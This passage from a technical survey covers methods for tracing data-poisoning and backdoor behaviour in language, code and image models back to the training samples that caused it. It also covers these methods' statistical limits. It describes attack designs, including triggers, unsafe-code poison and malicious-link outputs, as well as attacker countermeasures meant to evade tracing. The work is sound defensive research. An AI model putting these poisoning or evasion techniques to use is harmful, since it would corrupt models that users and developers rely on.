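A passage has no runner-up class, but an investigator can supply one by writing the proper completion. If y⁻ is the harmful completion and y⁺ the proper one, the margin is

m = log p(y⁻ | x) − log p(y⁺ | x)

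The margin is positive when the model gives the harmful completion a higher probability than the safe one, and zero on the boundary between the two. In the download example, the completions could be identical up to `verify=` and then end in `False` or `True`, so the shared tokens cancel out. If the model gives `False` a probability of 90% and `True` 9%, the margin is log(90/9), or about 2.3. An influence score for this margin estimates whether a training sample pushed the model towards the unsafe word, rather than towards Python in general.

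*Contrastive Error Attribution for Finetuned Language Models* (2022) already uses such a contrast to find training samples that make the model's wrong output more likely than a corrected version. A passage can have many correct versions, so the method uses the one closest to the error, which a person can produce by editing the model's output. The paper covers errors in generated text rather than deliberate attacks. According to the paper, the contrast makes little difference in two-class problems, which fits the earlier result that loss and margin rank samples in the same order in such problems.

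The margin depends on which proper completion the investigator writes, so two investigators could get different rankings. A negative margin doesn't guarantee a safe output, because a third completion may be more likely than both. After removing suspect samples and retraining, the investigator should therefore generate many completions and count the harmful ones.

### Cheaper gradients

Computing gradients only for adapters saves memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the model's weights and trains two thin matrices alongside each chosen weight matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million parameters, a rank-4 adapter has only 32,768. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* fine-tunes all its models with LoRA because gradient methods need too much memory and computation with full fine-tuning.

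Random projection shortens the gradient itself, as in UTrace. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) uses a version that assigns each entry to one of 65,536 buckets, gives it a plus or minus sign, and adds up each bucket. The sums take up about a quarter of a megabyte, compared with 6 gigabytes for the full gradient of a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Shortening the gradient to only 128 numbers would add an error of about 0.09 to each cosine similarity, which is about as large as the similarities in the experiment.

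Every entry in the gradient has to contribute to the result. An earlier version of Nautiyal's code kept only the first 65,536 entries, which covered about 43 rows of the table that stores a list of numbers for each token. The trigger's tokens were in other rows, so the results were meaningless.

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the influence function cheaper by avoiding the large matrix inversion. It approximates each layer's Hessian by an average over the training samples, plus a small constant λ to keep it invertible. Inverting this average is expensive, but each sample's own term has a simple inverse, so DataInf averages the inverses instead of inverting the average. *Unraveling Indirect In-Context Learning Using Influence Functions* (2025) writes out the resulting formula. Let v be the event's gradient in one layer, g the gradient of the sample under investigation, and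 gᵢ the gradient of training sample i. Then, with the sign that gives helpful samples a positive score,

v · H⁻¹ g ≈ (1/λ) [v · g − (1/n) Σᵢ (v · gᵢ)(gᵢ · g) / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)]

The first term in the brackets is the inner product that TracIn uses. The second subtracts what the event and the sample have in common with the rest of the training data. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of samples and parameters, with no repeated approximation steps.

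Swapping the two operations can cause a large error. For example, with one parameter, λ = 1, and two samples whose gradients are 0 and 3, the correct inverse is 1/5.5 ≈ 0.18, while the average of the inverses is 0.55. Based on its analysis of this error, the paper recommends the method for LoRA, where each layer has few trainable parameters.

### GradSentry

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, screen fine-tuning data before training, without an attack event. They use each sample's gradient for the output layer, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. This gradient is a matrix, and singular value decomposition splits it into separate directions, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The method then works as follows:

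1. Keep the first eighth of the matrix's rows and columns.
2. Find the 16 largest singular values and divide each by their sum, giving the shares p₁, …, p₁₆.
3. Compute the normalised entropy, −(1/log 16) Σ pⱼ log pⱼ.
4. Flag the sample if its entropy is above a threshold, set at the lowest point between the two peaks in the distribution of entropies. If there are no two clear peaks, use 0.7.

The entropy is 1 when all 16 directions are equally strong. If one direction has 90% of the total strength and the others share the rest equally, the entropy is about 0.21. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned samples to have higher entropy because the model has to learn both the normal task and the link between the trigger and the harmful output from each one.

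The researchers tested GradSentry on Llama-2-7B with four question-answering datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 training samples, 10% of them poisoned. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, words spread over several parts of the prompt, or a Bible-like style. The attacks worked about 50% to 99.5% of the time without a defence, and never after filtering. The table compares GradSentry with GraCeFul, an earlier method that clusters gradients. Precision is calculated from the published recall and F1 scores, and the "false alarms" columns give the share of samples flagged in clean data.

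| Dataset | GradSentry recall | GradSentry precision | GradSentry false alarms | GraCeFul recall | GraCeFul precision | GraCeFul false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| WebQA | 100% | 54–58% | 10.6% | 89–90% | 100% | 47.5% |
| FreebaseQA | 100% | 99.6–99.8% | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 4.3% |
| CoQA | 100% | 99.2–99.4% | 0.1% | 99–100% | 100% | 22.4% |
| NQ | 100% | 95% | 0.6% | 98–99.6% | 100% | 8.3% |

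On WebQA, GradSentry found all 340 poisoned samples but also flagged about 245 to 295 clean ones. GraCeFul missed 35 to 39 poisoned samples but flagged no clean ones, which would make it the better basis for an accusation. However, GraCeFul flagged almost half the samples when it was run on WebQA data with no poisoned samples, so an investigator would first have to know that the data was poisoned.

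GradSentry's recall stayed at 100% as the share of poison varied from 1% to 90%, which is impressive because clustering methods tend to fail when poison is very rare or makes up most of the data. But GradSentry's average F1 score fell to 82.4% at shares of 5% or less, so it flagged more clean samples for each poisoned one.

Answer length may also be a simpler explanation for the results than the one Zhao and colleagues offer. The output layer's gradient is a sum with one term per token, so a longer answer can spread it over more directions. Every attack used the same harmful output, an invitation to click a malicious link, which makes a short answer much longer. Testing clean answers of the same length would show how much of the effect comes from length. Because every attack used the same phrase, it is also unclear whether the method would work on harmful tokens outside the first eighth of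 the vocabulary.

Adapter gradients worked poorly. In the main comparison, the best adapter reached an F1 score of 25% with the automatic threshold and 67% with the best possible threshold, while the output layer reached 99.8% and 99.9%. Using adapters to save memory can therefore discard information that a particular method needs.

### Influence, meaning and unlearning

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) studies models that summarise documents. The attacker needs no trigger and plants articles with summaries altered to reverse the sentiment, add toxic language, change a fact or portray a demographic group unfairly. The defence ranks the training samples by the absolute value of their DataInf scores, averaged over 1,000 clean documents, and keeps the top 20% for four checks. One classifier compares the sentiment of the article and summary, another checks for toxic text,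 a third model tests whether the article supports the summary, and a count of negative descriptions is used to detect bias. A sample that fails any check counts as poison.

The tests covered nine models, from T5-Small to the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, and six datasets. When 10% of the samples were poisoned, the top fifth of the ranking contained 71% to 86% of the poisoned samples, compared with 20% for a random ranking. Influence alone would still be a poor basis for calling a sample poisoned, because even at 86%, fewer than half the samples in the top fifth would be poisoned. The checks on meaning raised precision to 86% to 96%. But they target the same four kinds of harm that the attackers planted, so they might miss other kinds, although an investigator who has observed an attack would know what harm to look for.

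The published recall of 84% to 94% can't be a share of all the poison. For the BART-Large model with reversed sentiment, the top fifth that went on to the checks contained only 86% of the poison, yet the published recall was 93%. If the 93% counts only the poison that reached the checks, the overall recall was about 80%. The same calculation gives about 60% for biased summaries with Vicuna.

The ranking isn't strictly a traceback either, since it measures influence on clean documents rather than on a harmful summary. Like Ma and colleagues' score, it doesn't distinguish samples that helped the attack from those that opposed it. An investigator could fix both problems by scoring samples against the harmful summary, or against its margin over a corrected one, and keeping the sign of each score.

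After identifying the poison, Thota and Nilizadeh make the model unlearn it by adjusting the model in the direction that raises its loss on those samples, for at most 50 steps. They stop early and restore an earlier checkpoint if the summaries lose more than 5% of their quality score. On average, this reversed 85.3% of the harmful behaviour, while the quality score fell by only 0.004. Unlearning samples chosen with TracIn reversed 68.0%. Retraining without the poison reversed all of it and took 18 minutes, compared with 14 for unlearning. For small models, saving four minutes is hardly worth leaving some of the harm in place. The case for unlearning is stronger for larger models, where it took about 8 minutes and retraining took several hours.

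An attacker who knows about the ranking can choose poison with less influence. When Thota and Nilizadeh spread the poison equally over samples with high, medium and low influence, recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

### Tracing unsafe code without gradients

*Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an observed attack, consisting of a prompt and the unsafe code that a model wrote in response. Its method, CodeTracer, does not use gradients because providers of large code models typically don't store them during training. That is a good reason not to rely on stored gradients, but a provider who still has the model and its fine-tuning data can compute new ones.

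CodeTracer looks for training files that resemble the unsafe code:

1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, describes the unsafe code in a structured "fingerprint" that covers the type of vulnerability, its basic form and ways to disguise it.
2. A second model converts the unsafe code and every function in the training files into lists of numbers. CodeTracer ranks each file by its most similar function and keeps the top 500 files.
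3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it has the same unsafe behaviour.

The tests used CodeGen-Multi, a code-completion model, fine-tuned on 80,000 clean Python files. Most attacks added 20 poisoned files, or 0.025% of the total. TrojanPuzzle, which makes several altered copies of each poisoned file, added 140. The attacks trained the model to suggest code that builds web pages from unchecked input, skips certificate checks, or opens a server to every network interface. Some disguised the unsafe code by renaming libraries or encoding their names.

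CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in the main tests, which covered eight attacks and all three vulnerabilities. It took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents per attack event. Gao and colleagues report its false positive rate as 0.00, which is misleading when so few files are poisoned. CodeTracer flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, so its precision was only about 22% to 44% for the attacks with 20 poisoned files. For TrojanPuzzle, precision was about 72% to 83%.

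Some of the clean files may contain the same unsafe code, written by an honest programmer. Removing all the accused files cut the attacks' success rate from between 17% and 89% to at most 3%. This suggests that the poisoned files caused the behaviour, but it is little evidence about the clean files removed with them.

The main baselines include only one gradient method, Shan and colleagues' procedure, which missed between 17% and 89% of the poisoned files and wrongly flagged between 68 and 330 clean ones. Gao and colleagues explain that poisoned code does not form a separate cluster. However, Shan and colleagues designed their procedure for classifiers, and its poor performance here doesn't show how GAS or TracIn, which the comparison left out, would have done.

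CodeTracer also resisted two attacks designed to fool it. One padded the unsafe functions with irrelevant code, and the other added comments telling a reader to ignore the unsafe part. But the method can find only poison that visibly resembles the model's output. To trace other poison, an investigator would still need gradients, internal representations or retraining.

### Planted behaviour and natural contamination

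Real datasets do not come with a list of the samples that caused a behaviour, so researchers plant known samples. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* plants harmful examples, backdoors and contaminated knowledge in the fine-tuning data of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, then tests whether attribution methods rank the planted samples highest.

Planted samples are a fair test of an attribution method only if they changed the model. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, checks this for false facts. After training on a mixture of true and false facts, models with about 1 billion parameters produced more of both. Llama 3.1 8B produced far more of the planted false answers but no more true ones, probably because it had already learned most of the true facts. The false answers therefore give an investigator a clearer change to trace.

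Planted samples can still be an unreliable ground truth for testing tracing methods if their effect depends on the clean data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that a small poisoned set may not create a backdoor on its own, but reliably does when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The effect appeared in language models and an image classifier. If every training example contains both the trigger and the bad behaviour, the model can learn to behave badly all the time. Adding clean examples without the trigger lets it learn to behave badly only when the trigger is present.

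This is a problem for any test that removes data. Removing the clean examples could end the backdoor, so an investigator might blame those examples for it. Shan and colleagues' procedure assumes the opposite, that an attack works at least as well without clean data.

Unwanted behaviour can also arise without an attacker. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) traces a harmful behaviour, triggered by a harmless-looking formatting instruction, to contaminated preference data, which teach a model which of two answers people prefer. The method computes how the model's internal activations differ when the behaviour occurs, then ranks the training samples by how closely they match that difference. Retraining from scratch after changing the top-ranked samples confirmed that those samples contributed to the behaviour.

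This approach works less well when no small group of samples is responsible. Nautiyal cites a 2026 study in which Blank and colleagues found that sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, came from samples throughout a preference dataset. Filtering out the sycophancy with a similar method would have required deleting much of the data.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model generates much of its own training data. It writes responses, called rollouts, and training makes the ones with high rewards more likely. An attacker might therefore alter the rewards rather than the text. The investigator then has to find the rollouts from which the model learned the behaviour.

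Nautiyal built BehaviorTrace to test whether gradients can do this. Nautiyal trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT". After a short supervised warm-up on 10 examples, the model trained for 1,000 steps with GRPO, which compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt, in this case four. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses could earn a bonus for containing "QZXBT". The responses that received the bonus served as the ground truth for testing the tracing.

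In an earlier, very similar experiment, removing those rollouts and retraining reduced the behaviour by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of other rollouts had no effect, so there was a real cause for an attribution method to find.

The table shows how well GAS found it, compared with a ranking by gradient length that ignored the behaviour. The middle columns give the share of bonus rollouts among the top-ranked ones when every rollout in a training step shares one gradient, where chance is about 0.09. The last two columns give the probability of ranking a response with "QZXBT" above one without it from the same group, where chance is 0.5.

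| Run | Trigger worked | Shared gradients, GAS | Shared gradients, length only | Separate gradients, GAS | Separate gradients, length only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 100% | 0.404 | 0.422 | 0.486 | 0.726 |
| 2 | 40% | 0.383 | 0.396 | 0.624 | 0.524 |
| 3 | 70% | 0.421 | 0.385 | 0.629 | 0.737 |

With shared gradients, GAS seems to do more than four times as well as chance, but so does ranking by gradient length. This is because GRPO produces no gradient in this setup when all four responses to a prompt get the same reward. A bonus for one of them creates a difference, so steps with bonuses tend to have longer gradients, whatever behaviour the bonus rewards. Among the steps that did change the model, no method was more than about 0.03 better than chance. None could do much better, because a shared gradient gives every rollout in the step the same score.

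Separate gradients should have solved this problem, but they introduced another because Nautiyal had stored only hashes of the original rollouts, so the test used new responses from a checkpoint at step 100. By then, between 82% and 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", and a response without it was unusual for the model. Ranking responses by their likelihood under the model worked at least as well as any gradient method. The last two columns of the table show results corrected for this, and neither GAS nor gradient length is consistently better.

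Sampling the same model again could change the result. In run 2, the first set of responses gave a GAS result of 0.624, which an investigator would have reported as a success. A new set lowered it to 0.526, which was no longer clearly above chance.

The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone gave a more consistent result. Nautiyal compared it with a target gradient computed from the same tokens in real responses, and the cosine similarities were 0.230, 0.114 and 0.295 in the three runs. When the target came from an artificial reply that began with "QZXBT", they were −0.027, 0.002 and −0.111. Investigators should therefore compute the event's gradient from the harmful words in their original context, rather than from a made-up example or the whole passage. It is less clear how to trace a behaviour such as sycophancy, which may not depend on any particular word.

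## How far the findings can be trusted

Tracing can go wrong even when nobody is trying to mislead the investigation. In Nautiyal's experiment, sampling the same model again turned an apparent success into a result close to chance. Errors can also arise because the scores are approximations, because training is partly random, or because clean samples vastly outnumber poisoned ones. An attacker who expects an investigation can make tracing even less reliable.

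### What influence scores predict

Koh and Liang's influence function is meant to predict how removing one training sample would change the loss on one input. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) tested this on networks of increasing size. For each input, they took the 40 training samples with the highest influence scores, removed each one separately, retrained briefly from the finished model, and compared the actual changes in loss with the predicted ones. The table gives the rank correlation, which is 1 when the actual and predicted changes put the samples in the same order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Each column uses a single test input, either the one with the highest loss or one with a middling loss.

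| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, middling loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, middling loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet (44,000 parameters) | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

With only 40 samples, two unrelated rankings will correlate beyond ±0.3 about one time in twenty, so small differences in the table mean little. The general decline is still clear, from good scores for the tiny network to poor ones for ResNet50, which is closer to what people use.

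Weight decay during training also affected how reliable the scores were. On a small dataset of flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without it. But on CIFAR-10, three of the five networks had better scores for the highest-loss input without weight decay, so an investigator can't use weight decay as a simple rule for deciding which models' scores to trust.

The correlation also varied widely with the choice of input, from 0.38 to 0.92 for a small network. It is hard to say where an attack event would fall in that range, because its loss is high against the correct label but low against the attacker's label, which tracing scores normally use.

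On ImageNet, the correlation was below 0.15 for both inputs that Basu and colleagues tried. Part of the problem was that retraining was an unreliable baseline. When they trained the original model for two more epochs on all the images, the loss on one of the inputs fell by 0.679, and changes of that size could easily hide the effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million. They suggest measuring the influence of groups instead, which also suits poisoning attacks better.

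Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain the poor match by splitting the gap between the influence estimate and full retraining into five parts:

- **Warm start.** The influence function describes changes near the finished model, but full retraining starts from random parameters and may end up somewhere else.
- **Proximity.** People usually add a small constant to the Hessian so that they can invert it. This has the same effect as a penalty for moving away from the current parameters.
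- **Non-convergence.** Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum. A retrained model may therefore differ partly because it trained for longer.
- **Linearisation.** The formula replaces a curve with a straight line.
- **Solver error.** The calculation only approximates the product with the inverse Hessian.

Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the gap. In most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions instead estimate fairly accurately what would happen if someone removed a sample but kept the model close to its current parameters and predictions.

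*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) similarly finds that influence functions can predict the effect of briefly fine-tuning the finished model on slightly different data, but that they become less accurate as training continues. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues revisited the earlier experiments and examined the metrics and procedures that researchers use to validate the scores. Some of the apparent fragility may therefore come from comparing the scores with the results of retraining.

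This defence of influence functions is reasonable, but it doesn't help much with poison. Because of the group effect, an accurate estimate of each image's influence would be close to zero for every image in a 5,000-image backdoor. If the poison changed the earlier layers at the start of training, small adjustments to the finished model may not reveal that change either.

The results for GAS showed that a score can find poison even if it is bad at predicting the effect of deleting a single sample. But investigators shouldn't present such a score as a measurement of how much harm a sample did.

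A high score may also reflect something other than the behaviour under investigation. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested this on small language models. They trained one model on data that included sentences with a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction, and another on the same data with all those sentences removed. They compared the two models to see whether the behaviour came from those sentences, and checked whether three influence methods ranked the sentences highly.

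The top-ranked sentences were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property itself. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite a study by Ruis and colleagues in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. In a poisoning case, a harmless text about the same subject could outrank the poisoned text that taught the model the harmful answer.

### Random seeds and a fixed training run

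Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the random seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the batches. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, show how this limits any attempt to predict the effect of changing the data. Let w list the weight of each training sample, with 0 for a removed sample and 1 for an ordinary one. Let f(w) be the event's loss after training with those weights, and f̂(w) the predicted loss. The average squared error over random seeds is then

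E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)]

A better method can reduce the first term on the right but not the variance. Suppose f is 1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and the attack succeeds in 45% of training runs, as gradient matching did in the undefended networks of Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman. The best prediction is 0.45, and its typical error is about 0.5. Even someone who knew the average effect of the data exactly could not reliably predict whether the attack would work in the next run.

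An investigator who wants to know whether the poison makes this training procedure produce bad models in general has to average over many seeds. Finding out what the poison did to the model that failed requires the original seed and batch order.

Averaging over random seeds is a sensible test for deliberate poisoning. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's threat model, the attacker may know the clean data, the training settings and any pretrained parameters, but not the random seed, so the attack has to work across seeds. If a failure appears with only one seed out of 20, ordinary variation is a more likely explanation than poisoning. But an attack with a 45% success rate would fail in more than half the runs, so retraining only a few networks may not be enough to detect it.

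Ilyas and Engstrom remove the randomness by fixing the seed and the batch order. Their method, MAGIC, then works backwards through the training run, from the last step to the first, and calculates how a tiny change in each sample's weight would have changed the final loss. This gives the exact derivative of the whole run, without the approximations that Bae and colleagues describe. The prediction is

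f̂(w) = f(1, …, 1) + Σᵢ (∂f/∂wᵢ)(wᵢ − 1)

Researchers tested MAGIC by removing random sets of training samples, retraining with everything else unchanged, and comparing the predicted losses with the actual ones. When they removed 1% of CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between the two was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model that they fine-tuned with LoRA, it was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. The predictions became less accurate when they removed more data, up to 20%.

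An estimate can also be almost perfect for the random removals in the test but useless for predicting the effect of removing all the poison. Suppose a backdoored model trained on k poisoned images gives the attacker's label a probability of k / (k + 50). With 5,000 poisoned images, the probability is 99.0%. A random 1% of the training set contains about 50 of them, and both the derivative and actual retraining give 99.0% after their removal. If the investigator removes all 5,000, the derivative predicts 98.0%, but the true probability is zero.

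The formula adds up individual effects, so a more accurate derivative cannot account for the group effect. MAGIC should do better on an attack with only a few poisons, where each one has a visible effect, but Ilyas and Engstrom did not test it on poisoning. An investigator could use it to identify suspected poisons, then retrain without the whole group under the original seed. Removing the same number of random samples in another run would show how much the output changes regardless of which samples are removed.

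MAGIC is practical for a single event. One CIFAR-10 prediction took about 15 minutes on a modern graphics processor, or three to five times as long as training the model. But the computing time grows with each event, because every event needs its own pass through the training run. The trainer would also have to keep enough information to reproduce the run exactly.

The harder requirement is that training must respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which many standard procedures don't do. Ilyas and Engstrom found that they could often fix this by training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point, but the calculation then leaves out any effect the data had during those steps. A model that has already failed may have been trained with a procedure that isn't smooth, and retraining with a different procedure would produce a different model from the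 one under investigation.

### Rare poison and false accusations

Even a very accurate method can flag mostly clean samples when poison is rare. Suppose a training set has one million samples, 250 of them poisoned, and a method flags 97% of the poisoned samples and 0.1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 243 poisoned samples and 1,000 clean ones, so about 80% of the flagged samples would be clean.

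| | Samples | Flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| Poisoned | 250 | 243 |
| Clean | 999,750 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,243 |

The precision is 243/1,243, or about 20%. Four out of five flagged samples are clean, even though the method correctly classifies 99.9% of the clean samples. To reach 90% precision, it could flag at most 27 clean samples, a false positive rate of about 0.003%.

Some published methods fall far short of this, and others do much better. Telltale's false positive rate on *Narcissus* poison was 0.61%, which would mean about 6,100 false accusations here. Shan and colleagues traced Bullseye Polytope on ImageNet with 99.3% precision, which corresponds to about one false accusation per investigation, out of 1.28 million images. But they measured that on attack events they already knew to be poisoning, with about 128 poisoned images in each training set. The method may not do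 as well on other kinds of data.

A second test can help a great deal if it makes different mistakes. If the investigator retests the 1,243 flagged samples with a method that again finds 97% of the poison but wrongly flags 1% of the clean samples, about 235 poisoned samples and 10 clean ones remain, so precision rises to 96%. This assumes that the clean samples flagged by the first test are no more likely than other clean samples to be flagged by the second. Two gradient methods would probably flag the same unusual photographs, which would make the improvement much smaller. Combining a gradient score with delivery records or a retraining test would be safer.

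Grouping the samples by source may not solve the problem either. If the million samples came from 10,000 websites with 100 samples each, about 950 innocent websites would have at least one flagged sample. An investigator who treated a single flag as evidence would suspect nearly a tenth of the websites.

### Poison, ordinary mistakes and natural backdoors

All these calculations assume that the training data contained poison. Shan and colleagues' procedure rules out poisoning if it can't clear either group in the first round, and it attributed none of the 500 ordinary mistakes in their tests to poison.

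Zero errors in 500 trials is encouraging but still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.6%. If users reported 10,000 mistakes and only ten came from poison, a 0.6% error rate would send about 60 ordinary mistakes on to the next stage, which would search for training samples to blame for them.

Some ordinary mistakes also depend on particular clean samples. In the film review example of Yang, Jain and Wallace, one correctly labelled training review caused the error. Unlearning a large group that did not contain that review might leave the error just as strong. Shan and colleagues' procedure would then treat the group as clean and keep searching, and it could end by identifying the correctly labelled review as poisoned. Their 500 trials suggest that this is uncommon in image and malware classifiers, but Shan and colleagues did not deliberately select mistakes of this kind.

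FIT, which Hammoudeh and Lowd built on GAS, provides another test. If an attacker can add only a few samples, each one has to be very influential, so the target should have an unusual number of highly influential training samples. Other inputs tend to have many weak influences and few strong ones. FIT compares these patterns across inputs, so an investigator can check whether the failure looks unusual before identifying any sample as poisoned. The argument is less convincing when the attacker can plant thousands of samples, because no single one then has to be very influential.

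A backdoor trigger can work on a model that was never poisoned. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports patterns that act like backdoor triggers in models trained on clean data, including a model the researchers downloaded. One of the patterns covers 6% of the image. If a sticker reliably makes a model misread stop signs, an investigator should try the same sticker on a model trained only on trusted data. If it works there too, the suspect samples may not be the cause.

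In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that detecting backdoors is impossible without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats without changing the labels. After training, adding a hat to a picture of something else made the model more likely to predict "cat". The hat works as a trigger, but a cat in a hat is still a plausible photograph with the correct label.

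Suppose two people each send the same 500 photographs of cats in hats, one to create a backdoor and the other because they like hats. The files are identical, so any method that examines only the files and the models trained on them must classify both people the same way and will be wrong about one of them.

Natural data can contain a trigger that nobody planted. Khaddaj and colleagues made an ImageNet model predict "tennis ball" by adding a tennis ball to other pictures, and they cite an earlier finding that deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. An attacker could use either trigger without changing the training set.

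They then look at what existing defences assume, often without saying so:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poison lies apart from clean data in the network's representation | The attacker designs poison that blends in |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small size | The trigger is a large but natural-looking object, such as a hat |
| Poison does not help the model classify clean data | The attacker uses suitable clean-label poison |
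| Common natural features are enough for good accuracy | The model needs rare features that appear in only a few samples |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training set. A feature here is anything that an image either has or lacks, such as cat ears or a red square. Let g(k) be the model's average margin on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it, with each test image left out of training. The strength of the feature is then

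s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

One more picture of a rare dog breed might help a model recognise that breed a lot, which would make the breed a strong feature, whereas one more picture with grass in it would change very little. To measure the strength of a backdoor, the researchers put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changed the labels of those images, and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detection method uses an approximation that needs less compute, and removes the images that contain the strongest feature. They prove guarantees for it under the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature, and report that it works on a range of standard attacks.

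The argument for this assumption is that a successful backdoor must have a strong effect. If some natural feature is stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first. This reasoning makes sense for protecting a model but is a poor basis for accusing anyone, because a clean training set also has a strongest feature, and the people who supplied those images did nothing wrong. An attacker might also accept a backdoor that is weaker than some natural feature but harder to notice.

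Investigators often have more than the training files, which is one reply to the impossibility argument. They know from an attack event which output to explain, and retraining can show whether the cat photographs caused it. Neither establishes intent, because the photographs would have the same effect whoever supplied them. Comparison with trusted data from another source might show that hats are unusually common in one delivery, and editing records might show who added them. The result of Khaddaj and colleagues does not rule out such evidence, because it applies to methods that have only the data and the models.

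### Easy and hard targets

Attack tests that choose targets at random include some that are easy to attack and some that are hard. Shan and colleagues traced only attacks that had succeeded, as did Hammoudeh and Lowd. This is realistic, since an investigation starts after a failure, but it skews tracing tests toward easy targets. Suppose an attack succeeds on 90% of easy targets and 10% of hard ones, and researchers try equal numbers of each. The overall success rate is 50%, but 90% of the successful attacks are on easy targets.

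If a tracing method had a precision of 99% on the easy targets and 60% on the hard ones, its average would be about 95%, and someone investigating an attack on a hard target would trust it far too much. Hard targets could also turn out to be easier to trace. The poison has to influence the model strongly to change the output on a hard target, which should leave a clear trace in the gradients and a large effect when the investigator removes the poison. An easy target may have been close to the boundary already, so removing a few clean samples could correct the output just as removing poison could.

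Whether easy or hard targets are more realistic depends on the attacker's aim. Someone who wants to make a model fail on any stop sign can pick the easiest one. In an example from Hammoudeh and Lowd, a retailer wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails, and has to target those emails whether they are easy or hard. Tracing tests would be more informative if they reported precision and recall separately for easy and hard targets. An investigator can at least check how confidently a clean model classifies the input, and compare the case with test results for similar inputs.

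### Attackers who expect an investigation

Shan and colleagues tested their procedure against attackers who know how it works, including how it turns samples into gradients. These attackers can see all the training data, the network's design and the training settings. They can change each input value by up to 10%, or place a trigger anywhere and give it any values.

The attackers tried to disrupt the clustering in three main ways: moving the poison's gradients closer to those of clean samples, adding harmless "helper" samples to fill the gap between poison and clean data, and splitting the poison into two groups. The table gives results for the Trojan backdoor on VGGFace and for Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10. For the first two methods, it shows the strongest setting in the published tables at which the attack still worked at all.

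| Attack | Countermeasure | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trojan | None | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Trojan | Gradients closer to clean data | 28.3% | 95.9% | 96.7% |
| Trojan | 10,000 helper samples | 21.0% | 94.1% | 98.7% |
| Trojan | Poison in two groups | 97.1% | 97.3% | 96.9% |
| Bullseye Polytope | None | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Gradients closer to clean data | 8.7% | 95.9% | 95.1% |
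| Bullseye Polytope | 10 helper samples | 13.1% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The attack failed long before the tracing did when the poison's gradients were moved closer to those of clean data and helpers were added. It stopped working completely with 15,000 helpers for Trojan or 20 for Bullseye Polytope. This fits the idea that poison must affect the model differently from clean data to work, so making its gradients look clean also makes it harmless.

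Splitting the Trojan poison, by contrast, left the attack with nearly all of its success. The attackers could not push the two groups very far apart, probably because all the images had the same trigger and the same purpose. Precision and recall each fell by about three percentage points, which Shan and colleagues treat as a minor loss. But if the attackers again poisoned 10% of VGGFace's 2.6 million photographs, the number of clean images wrongly identified as poison would rise from about 500 to about 7,000, which could do a lot of harm to innocent contributors.

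Other attempts had less effect:

- **Source-specific triggers.** The trigger works only on certain kinds of images, which makes poison and clean data hard to separate in the network's representation. The gradients still separated them, and precision and recall fell by less than 4%.
- **Two triggers in one input.** The attacker plants two backdoors with the same target label and uses both at once. Precision and recall stayed above 98.4%, because the gradients of both sets of poison ended up in the same region.
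- **More poison.** With up to half of the training set poisoned, precision stayed above 95% and recall above 92% under all the countermeasures. The precision is less impressive than it looks, since random accusations would be right half the time.

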